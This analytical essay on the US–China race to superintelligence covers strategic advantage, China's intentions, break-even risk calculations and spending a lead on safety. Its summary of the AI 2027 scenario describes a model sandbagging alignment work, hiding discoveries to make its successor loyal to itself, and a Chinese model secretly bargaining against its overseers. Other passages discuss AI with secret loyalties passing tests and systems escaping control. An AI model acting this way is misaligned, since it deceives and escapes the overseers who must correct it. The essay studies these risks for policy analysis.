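Before soldiers can use a newly designed weapon, somebody has to build factories, train crews and settle thousands of small disputes about how to organise the work. Pruet and colleagues interviewed Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who compared a military that cannot absorb new technology to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

Hacking would avoid many of these delays because it needs no new factories. But Fearon expects that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government.

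Leaders would also have to be willing to try. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two scholars stress that this would be a large gamble, because a president would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons trusting that the AI had made no serious mistake. They add that political and ethical constraints kept the United States from using its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. That precedent is somewhat reassuring, but a different government might behave differently.

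A rival that steals the leader's models might catch up quickly, so espionage could make the leader's advantage brief. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that spies and leakers work at human speed, so they might be too slow in an intelligence explosion.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that good security would not be enough to give a state a decisive strategic advantage, because the state must also control its most powerful AI systems. A short lead would be most valuable in a fast intelligence explosion, but that is also when the leader is most likely to lose control of those systems.

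### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could become almost the whole of the world economy. Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks growth could accelerate once countries can turn their output into more workers by building more AI systems and robots. It illustrates this with the equation

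Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k determines how strongly output feeds back into growth. A country that starts out larger then grows faster. For example, suppose that one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and that the larger bloc's output would become infinite after 30 years. The larger bloc has 71% of world output after 20 years and 94% after 29. No real economy becomes infinite, but the gap could become huge before physical limits stopped the acceleration.

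Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if all countries accelerated at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent this, the leader needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States alone about 70%.

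Forethought is most worried about the objection that followers can copy technology more easily than leaders can invent it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would want to sell to them. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots. Those robots would build more robots, and the new industry would develop in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by American companies.

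Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. In the scenario it thinks most likely, the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's export controls on chips. The bloc could then make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes. Less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth.

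The essay sets aside military intervention, but a nuclear-armed country that was becoming economically irrelevant might have years to notice and make threats. If Fearon is right, even a bloc with 99% of world output couldn't safely invade such a country. The bloc could still take most of the future's wealth, but it might not be able to make its rival obey.

### How long a lead would have to be

The length of a useful lead depends on the takeoff, meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose the leader designs a system that could disarm its rival and needs five years to build it. The rival understands the design only when its own research catches up, and then needs three years to build a countermeasure. The leader can use its weapon for a period of

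lead + time to build the countermeasure − time to build the weapon.

With a one-year lead, the result is 1 + 3 − 5 = −1, so the countermeasure is ready a year before the weapon. The leader gains an opportunity only if its lead exceeds two years. In a slow takeoff like this one, a lead of a few months would hardly help the leader dominate, and even Aschenbrenner's two years might be too short.

If AI makes everything in the example ten times as fast, the leader needs six months for the weapon and the rival needs 3.6 months for the countermeasure. Any lead above 2.4 months then gives the leader an opportunity, and a two-year lead makes it last more than 21 months. If AI speeds up only the research, the weapon and the countermeasure still take five and three years to build, so the leader again needs a lead of more than two years. A short lead is therefore most dangerous when the weapon needs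 little construction, as with hacking.

These numbers are invented, and a rival that saw thousands of new satellites overhead would probably start countermeasures before it understood the design. "Slow" is also hard to define. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines a "soft takeoff" as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, which could mean a century of change in one to ten years. The author originally argued that even such a takeoff could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, but later found an important flaw in one of the key arguments.

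### Acting on a belief in dominance

Governments have to decide what to do before anyone knows which of these cases they are in. Karl Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not their beliefs are true. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expect this, they have a reason to race or even to consider a preventive attack, even if Fearon is right that their deterrent would survive.

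Governments might not find out that they are wrong about whether superintelligence would bring dominance, because nobody can test a disarming strike in peacetime. Underestimating the danger from a rival may also lose a government its independence, which is worse than wasting a great deal of money by exaggerating it. A leader who thinks there is only a 5% chance that superintelligence would bring dominance could therefore still decide to race.

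Pimpale expects such fears to affect nuclear policy before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors. Countries might enlarge their arsenals, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing their missiles before an incoming weapon has landed. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war before either side had gained an advantage.

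## Whether China is racing, and how much risk beating it would justify

A government that fears Chinese superintelligence has a reason to hurry only if somebody in China is likely to build it soon. The evidence for this is mixed, though American officials often take it for granted. It is mixed partly because "China" can mean its AI companies, the Communist Party or the armed forces, which may want different things.

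### Evidence that China seeks superintelligence

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race to China date from that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. However, a country can lead in AI without building superintelligence.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have gone further and said they want to build AGI. Some Chinese developers are also interested in recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described them in June as trying to close the gap with American companies. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist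 was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. A company that automated its own research might reach superintelligence even if it didn't take the prospect seriously.

Anthropic also points to state funding and military use. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Chinese military strategists hope to overtake the American armed forces through "intelligentization", their term for building AI into weapons and command systems. The army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for hacking. Paul Triolo argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian and have few or no military links. Both accounts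 could be accurate, since an army can buy a model that a company built for civilian use. But a drone swarm needs cheap and reliable software, so we can learn little from these purchases about whether the army wants superintelligence.

### Evidence that adoption comes first

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, an August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These figures come from Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("The AI race is getting out of control"), a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, which adds that no outsider quite knows what the percentages measure. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the plan. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems.

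China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Even this may be a weaker commitment than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If Chinese leaders believe this comparison, they have little reason to think that arriving a year late would be disastrous.

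The party leadership and the State Council issued further guidelines in October 2026. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes 19 measures, including expanding AI Plus, monitoring AI for dangers and preparing for emergencies. The guidelines call for faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies but discourage speculative or duplicative investment. Governments in a hurry usually accept duplication, as the United States did when the Manhattan Project pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work.

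Spending also suggests that China isn't attempting a crash programme. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market flotation, when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a serious state project would have to. In The Wire China, the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is imminent, and that it is unclear whether the country's top leaders want it.

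China's leaders might have good reason not to race. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials intent on widespread uses of AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. A ruling party that cares so much about control should be wary of a machine it might not be able to control. In November 2026 an article in the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs cautions that it may reflect only the journal's own view.

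Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different priorities partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on the industry. A lab short of chips will work on efficiency and practical products whatever its long-term goal. With many more chips, it might behave much more like an American lab.

### Rival readings of the evidence

In his fullest account, a book chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this, concluded more cautiously in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", at least in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. The American government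 hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Some American companies have profited from the story that China is racing. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, says that one official later concluded the warning was just a sales pitch.

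Anthropic, by contrast, says the Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and that no country except the United States has such well-funded and talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Because Anthropic counts adoption as part of the contest, it sees AI Plus as one way China competes.

These positions are less opposed than they sound, because China can want to be the leading AI power without trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate everyone else. If China wants only to lead in AI, a crash programme for superintelligence is much harder to justify. If it mainly wants better factories and more exports, the United States might have to work harder on its own, but the United States would have no reason to take greater risks with a machine that could escape human control.

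The published evidence on Chinese state policy favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. That evidence is somewhat less independent than it looks, because he co-wrote the article in The Wire China, a co-author of his wrote the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. The absence of a state plan also doesn't settle whether China is racing, because American companies started working towards AGI without one and Chinese companies could do the same.

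### How an imagined race becomes a real one

In 1957 American planners feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. The US Air Force estimated what Soviet factories could produce and forecast 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast was badly wrong, but by 1960 Washington had already decided to speed up its own missile programme.

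A similar mistake about AI could become true because people act on it. American officials who believe that China is racing restrict its access to chips and urge their own companies to go faster. Chinese officials conclude that they can't rely on foreign technology, so they spend more on their own. When the spending produces better chips and models, the American officials take them as proof that they were right. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, calls this a technological security dilemma and points out that it can escalate without either side wanting it to. The magazine has an obvious interest in blaming American controls, but Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a group of British experts, and Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel compelled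 to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

The story may also weaken people in China who argue for caution. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan while experts were meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for those in China who advocate safety rules.

But the United States did not create all of China's ambition. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national fund for the chip industry years before the American export controls. China would probably have sought its own advanced chips anyway. American policy more plausibly affects how urgently China pursues them, and whether it comes to see superintelligence as the goal.

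Better information might not reassure people in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking them how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently scored behind American ones, yet Americans keep finding other reasons to worry, such as China's electricity supply or its number of engineers. Qian thinks many of them mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, which could make China appear to be racing even if it isn't.

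### A dictatorship that nobody could remove

Someone could accept all this and still want to race as insurance. Chinese intentions might change within months. And if a Chinese victory would be terrible and permanent, even a small chance of it could matter more than a large chance of a less serious harm.

Dictators usually lose power through a coup, a revolt or a defeat in war, or they die and their successors change course. Situational Awareness's argument about obedient machines mainly concerns coups and revolts. Anthropic makes the same argument, and adds that the state already combines facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications in Xinjiang to repress people on a scale that humans alone could not manage. The government still needed a great many police and guards there, so Xinjiang is better evidence that AI can extend repression than that it can replace the people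 who carry it out.

Even a ruler with obedient machines will eventually die. A successor might want reform, or several candidates might each control some of the machines. The ruler could try to prevent this by ordering the AI to enforce the same policies forever, but would then have to trust it completely. The dictatorship could also lose a war unless it had a decisive military advantage, and James Fearon's work on nuclear deterrence gives some reason to doubt that it would.

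The permanence argument gives racing only limited support, because a government can watch its citizens without having the world's best AI. If the United States reached superintelligence two years before China, the Communist Party could still automate its police two years later. Winning would keep the party from ruling Americans, but it would free people in China only if the United States then overthrew the party or forced it to give up such systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could do this without unacceptable losses. Without that assumption, a permanent dictatorship in China remains possible whoever wins, and an American victory would mainly protect the freedom of people outside China.

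### Power in the winning country

Rendall and colleagues also reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Forethought examined this danger in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the simplest case, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Less visibly, the people who train the systems could give them secret loyalties, so that military robots pass every test and later side with one person. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable AI, which it could use to plan a takeover, hack its opponents or design weapons that nobody else can match.

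American courts, elections and newspapers are real advantages, and China lacks equivalents. But these institutions depend partly on people who refuse illegal orders. Today, a president who wanted to ignore a lost election would need thousands of officers and officials to go along. If machines did their jobs, he might need only the people who controlled the machines. The United States would start with better protection than China but could still lose much of it during the race.

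How a country races affects this danger. Aschenbrenner expects the government to bring the leading American laboratories together in one project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought tentatively opposed such a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. Separate companies can watch one another, and a company whose competitors have similar systems can't easily dictate terms to a government. Forethought was unsure whether a merger would help against China, since pooling compute might lengthen the lead but the merger might also alarm Beijing into racing harder.

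*Please Don't Win the AI Race* makes the related point that an American victory would not guarantee prosperity and global democracy. None of this makes an American and a Chinese victory equally good, but it does mean we should compare a Chinese victory with the American government that a race would probably produce, which may be worse than the present one.

### The break-even risk

One way to judge how much extra risk a better chance of winning would justify is to give each outcome a value. Let a safe future under American leadership be worth 1, a safe future under the rival v, and loss of control 0. Loss of control is worth 0 whoever builds the superintelligence because, as IAPS observes, one that American developers failed to control could disempower both countries.

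Suppose that without racing the United States has a 50% chance of getting there first, and that the risk of loss of control is 10%. Suppose also that racing raises the chance of winning to 90%, and call the total risk of loss of control in that case R. The value of each choice is the probability that humans keep control, multiplied by the average value of the futures in which they do:

without racing: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v)

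with racing: (1 − R) × (0.9 + 0.1v)

Racing pays only if the second value exceeds the first. Setting them equal and solving for R gives the highest risk at which racing still breaks even:

R = 1 − 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) / (0.9 + 0.1v).

If a rival's victory would be very bad, with v = 0.2, restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and racing is worth (1 − R) × 0.92. The two are equal when 1 − R = 0.54 / 0.92 = 0.587, so racing is the better choice if its total risk stays below about 41%.

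If the rival's victory would be only somewhat worse than an American one (v = 0.8), restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and racing is worth (1 − R) × 0.98. The two are equal when 1 − R = 0.81 / 0.98 ≈ 0.827, so the limit on R is about 17%.

The 50%, the 90% and the 10% are all guesses, and v is a moral judgement as well as a forecast. If v is 1, beating China justifies no extra risk. If v is 0, so that Chinese rule would be as bad as losing control, the limit is 50%. Someone who thinks a global tyranny would be worse than extinction would make v negative. At v = −0.5 the limit is 74%, and at v = −1 any risk short of certainty would be acceptable.

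Officials might actually reason this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

The result also depends on how China behaves. The table gives the limits for several changes to the example.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk, v = 0.2 | Highest acceptable risk, v = 0.8 |
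|---|---|---|
| Original example | 41% | 17% |
| China isn't racing, so racing raises the American chance only from 80% to 90% | 18% | 12% |
| China responds by speeding up, so racing raises the chance only from 50% to 60% | 21% | 12% |
| Racing makes one American victory in five end in a dictatorship, also worth v | 30% | 14% |

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, the second row is closer to the truth than the first. Even someone who dreads a Chinese victory could then accept only 8 percentage points more risk than the 10% that exists without racing. In the last row, the danger of an American dictatorship lowers the acceptable risk, but there is still a case for racing.

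### Objections to the calculation

Supporters of racing can object that the example treats American restraint as equally safe whoever wins. If the United States holds back and a careless rival gets there first, the risk of loss of control could be much higher than 10%. Anthropic's evidence that few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests gives this some weight. Suppose that a Chinese victory carries a 30% risk, whether or not the United States races, and that R now means the risk when the United States wins. With v = 0.8, restraint is worth

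0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.73,

and racing is worth

0.9 × (1 − R) + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8.

The limit rises from 17% to about 25%. With v = 0.2 it rises only from 41% to 44%, because a Chinese victory is worth less under that assumption, so a catastrophe would destroy less value. The objection therefore matters most to people who don't think a Chinese victory would be especially bad, as long as the machine stayed under control. The objection also depends on Chinese developers remaining more careless than Americans who are racing.

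Critics of racing can object that China can do the same calculation. A Chinese planner who valued a Chinese victory at 1 and an American one at 0.2 would also find racing attractive at any risk below 41%. If both countries raced and neither gained on the other, the American chance of winning would still be 50%. With v = 0.2, the United States would then have exchanged a future worth 0.54 for one worth 0.6 × (1 − R), which is 0.42 at a risk of 30%. Each government's choice would have looked sensible by itself, but both would be worse off than if neither had raced.

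A supporter could answer that China will race whatever the United States does, so restraint would leave Americans with much less than a 50% chance. China's policy so far gives little reason to assume this, though an American crash programme could.

The calculation also assumes that one side will win. The Lowy Institute doubts that the contest has a clear end point and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. If China got there a few months later and the United States couldn't use those months to dominate it, both countries would have superintelligence. Raising the chance of arriving first from 50% to 90% would then gain the United States much less than the example assumes, and the danger of losing control would remain.

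## How a lead could be spent on safety

In the break-even calculation, the risk of losing control was fixed once a country decided to race. Aschenbrenner would reply that a leader with time to spare can reduce that risk by spending part of its lead on safety work when that work matters most.

### Stopping and slowing down

Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader could spend its lead on safety by stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He also suggests that it could keep going but use a large share of its compute for alignment research, which would leave less for making its models more capable.

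A complete stop costs a month of lead for every month it lasts. A leader that keeps developing at a fraction f of its normal speed loses only 1 − f months of lead per month. If the rival's pace stays the same, a lead of L months then lasts for

L / (1 − f) months.

| Lead | Position after a six-month stop | Time at half speed before the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 4 months |
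| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 14 months |
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 48 months |

This is why Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a two-month and a two-year lead could easily be decisive. A two-month lead would run out long before a six-month delay ended, but a leader with two years could delay that long three times and still be six months ahead.

Slowing down makes a lead last longer than stopping does, but the leader keeps getting closer to dangerous systems. At half speed, it makes seven months' worth of progress in 14 months. Slowing down helps only if alignment research can keep up with the slower progress.

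### What has to go right

The leader has to know roughly how long its lead is, which is difficult because companies don't release everything they build. According to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI published results for its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. A rival that looked only at released models would have been almost four months out of date. If American officials judged a Chinese laboratory only by its released models, they might begin a six-month pause with a lead of only three months. They might also underestimate their lead and never dare to pause.

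The leader also has to recognise when its systems become dangerous. If it stops development too early, its researchers will study systems that aren't yet dangerous, and the lead may be gone by the time dangerous ones appear. If it stops too late, it may be relying on AI systems that are already sabotaging the research. The evidence will probably be ambiguous, since a system that is good at deceiving people will look much like one that behaves well.

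Then somebody has to be willing to stop. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes what a hypothetical developer called Magma should do if its only goal is to minimise the risk of a takeover by AI or by humans. Real developers also have investors and customers, and their government may want them to hurry. All of these people can easily see what they would lose by stopping, while the danger may still be a disputed finding in an internal memo. Trump has treated the American lead as a reason not to slow down, so a longer lead wouldn't necessarily make someone like him more cautious.

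Researchers also need a productive way to use the time. Six months could be very valuable if they have promising ideas they haven't had time to test, but if they have no idea how to align a superintelligence, they may spend them on experiments that fail.

Finally, the rival must not use the pause to catch up faster than expected. Theft is especially dangerous then, because the leader may have a powerful model that it has decided not to use. A rival that steals the model can use it immediately and skip the months of caution.

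If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. They probably aren't independent, since a well-run company is more likely to have both good security and a sound view of the danger. A longer lead makes only some of the conditions easier to meet. It gives more room for mistakes about the rival's position and more time for research, but does little to help anyone recognise a deceptive system.

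### The slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how a company might use a lead. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In September 2027, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. By running 300,000 copies of it, the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

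The company's safety researchers then notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if the copies had been doing the work badly on purpose. Other tests suggest that the copies often process ideas about deception and takeover, but these tests also give false alarms. After a memo about the findings leaks, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. In the scenario's other branch, the company keeps racing and humans lose control.

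The slowdown begins with measures that take little time. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise. The researchers question the copies separately about their past research and work out from the contradictory answers that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it meant to use to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in English the researchers can read.

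Safer-1 is easier to supervise than Agent-4 but much less capable. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. A leader that chooses safety therefore loses time and then has to work with a weaker system. The table above leaves out this loss of capability.

By December the lead is gone. The president uses emergency powers to make the five next-largest American developers sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which restores the lead. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks also slow Chinese progress by 40%. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the racing branch.

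The two-month lead covers only the start of the slowdown. The rest depends on OpenBrain's advantage in compute, which it can use to regain its lead. If DeepCent had had as many chips, the same pause would have put China ahead for good or forced OpenBrain to cut it short. Even with the extra compute, people still disagree about whether OpenBrain's superintelligence is really aligned once it has been built. Some beg for more time, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

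The slowdown also doesn't make the Chinese system safe. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that fails. Its next model becomes superhuman and betrays China in a secret bargain with the American model. A leader could therefore use its lead well and still face a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence a few weeks later. To prevent that, it would have to share its safety methods in a form the rival trusted, or stop the rival from finishing its system.

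Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their technical assumptions optimistic and stress that they don't recommend this path. Their story is useful because it estimates how long each step would take, with a total of more than two months even under favourable assumptions, but it isn't evidence that a slowdown would work.

### Greenblatt's four plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compares strategies by how much time they would provide. He starts with how much political will there is, since that limits what anyone can do.

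| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which makes lead time for American companies a top national security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, without much help from government | Much of a lead of two to nine months |
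| D | Perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees at a company that won't spend its lead | About 3% of the company's compute |

Aschenbrenner's two-year lead fits Plan B. Officials could carry out their part of that plan without worrying about alignment if they wanted the lead for military reasons and let developers spend it on safety.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at under 10% with Plan A, roughly 20% with Plan C and roughly 45% with Plan D. These are personal judgments. The leading company might be equally far ahead in Plans C and D, but in Plan C it is more willing to use its lead for safety. If Greenblatt is even approximately right, persuading a company with a six-month lead to spend it on safety would reduce the risk more than extending the lead of a company that wouldn't.

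### A country's lead and a company's lead

In Plan C, the lead is how far the leading company is ahead of other companies that would do less about safety, some of which are American. The United States can therefore be well ahead of China while no American company has much time to spend on safety.

Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model changed 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

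Two recent releases fit the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scores 161.3 on the index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, scores 161.0. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the difference is too small to show which model is better.

Seven weeks is only a rough guide to a company's lead. It is the median for individual models, and a company can overtake its own model. Release dates also depend on marketing and testing, not just on when a company develops a capability. Still, a company that stopped for six months under these conditions would expect at least one American competitor to pass it.

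The following budget assumes that the United States is seven months, or about 30 weeks, ahead of China, and that the second-best American company is seven weeks behind the best. Each allowance is an invented figure, equal to roughly a quarter of the lead.

| | All American companies stop together | One company stops alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest competitor that keeps going | 30 weeks | 7 weeks |
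| Allowance for misjudging that competitor's position | −8 weeks | −2 weeks |
| Advantage to keep at the end | −8 weeks | −2 weeks |
| Time available for a complete stop | 14 weeks | 3 weeks |

Fourteen weeks is about half the delay Aschenbrenner has in mind. In three weeks, a company might be able to investigate a suspicious result, but it would struggle to retrain a large model and test it properly.

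A company that stops for longer gives the lead to an American competitor, at least at first, rather than to China. Whether this is dangerous depends on how careful the competitor is, so a company that thinks it is unusually careful has a reason to keep going. This is the same reasoning as the argument for staying ahead of China.

*AI 2027* avoids most of this problem by giving OpenBrain a large lead over its American competitors and then merging them into it. By early 2026 several companies were competing for first place, so the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. In that scenario, OpenBrain would lose first place if it paused for two months, even if China had no AI programme.

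The government could use the national lead to gain time for safety work by merging the companies or by making them all slow down together. A merger would concentrate power, as Forethought warns. A required slowdown would leave the companies separate, but it would have to cover models they use only internally, because those models would be doing the research in an intelligence explosion.

### Whether months of work could be enough

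People who think a few months could suffice usually expect AI to do most of the alignment research. Two months would produce almost 12 years of ordinary progress at Agent-4's speed, or a little over three years at Safer-1's. But these speedups are for research that makes AI more capable, where researchers can measure whether an experiment improved the model. Alignment research may speed up much less, because humans have to check work by systems they don't yet trust.

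Anthropic has described one kind of safety work that extra time could clearly make possible. Researchers audit a model repeatedly during training, using several methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they try to identify the cause, then retrain from an earlier stage. They repeat this until the model appears aligned, or until it keeps failing in similar ways and they have to change plans.

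With more time, the company can make more attempts at building an aligned system, but this helps less than it sounds. In this example, each attempt takes three weeks and has a 10% chance of producing an aligned system. The audit passes every aligned system, but also mistakenly passes 5% of misaligned ones. The company accepts the first system that passes. The last column gives the results for a 1% chance of success per attempt.

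| Outcome (rounded) | 2 attempts, 10% chance each | 10 attempts, 10% chance each | 10 attempts, 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accepts an aligned system | 19% | 55% | 8% |
| Company accepts a misaligned system by mistake | 8% | 25% | 38% |
| Nothing passes | 73% | 21% | 54% |

Going from two attempts to ten almost triples the chance of success, but it also triples the chance of accepting a misaligned system. Either way, about 31% of the systems that pass the audit are misaligned. An audit that missed only 1% of misaligned systems would reduce that share to about 8%, so a company with a few months to spend should probably use many of them to improve its tests.

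The last column is closer to how pessimists see the problem. If alignment is that hard, more than four-fifths of the systems that pass are misaligned, and extra time mostly gives the company more chances to mistake a misaligned system for an aligned one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would put the chance of success near zero. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what goals the systems end up with. Developers can practise on systems too weak to escape, but their methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to escape, because nobody gets to try again if they fail. On this view, a two-year lead is no better than a two-month lead, because neither is nearly long enough to turn alignment into a mature science, and Yudkowsky and Soares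 want a worldwide halt.

The disagreement is mainly about how much we can learn from systems that people can still correct. If methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next with little change, it is reasonable to hope they will also work on superintelligence. If each generation needs new methods, a pause before superintelligence might produce methods that work well only on the models that already exist. Nobody can test the methods on a superintelligence before one is built, so success with weaker models can make it more likely that they will work but can't settle the question.

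Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, prefer a strategy they call "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the ability to stop AI development and then use it. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, their report favours this strategy because it depends on the fewest conditions. Spending a lead on safety does worse by that standard, because it needs at least five things to go right and works only if alignment is not too hard.

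According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for people to understand. In July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

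*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes a proposal for developers to stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and use them for alignment research for roughly ten years. Guards and monitoring would not contain a superintelligence, so developers would have to stop before building one. Ten years is five times the lead that Aschenbrenner wants, and no country is likely to get that far ahead by racing.

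Even a long delay can leave the world in more danger if it ends badly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under the AI 2040 proposal, software progress would pause around 2030 while companies kept building data centres. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra compute could help with safety research, but if the agreement broke down, the intelligence explosion would be much faster than the one the agreement had prevented. A country that paused alone and kept adding chips would run the same risk on a smaller scale, particularly if a rival's progress forced it to resume before the safety work was done.

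## What game theory says about leads and safety

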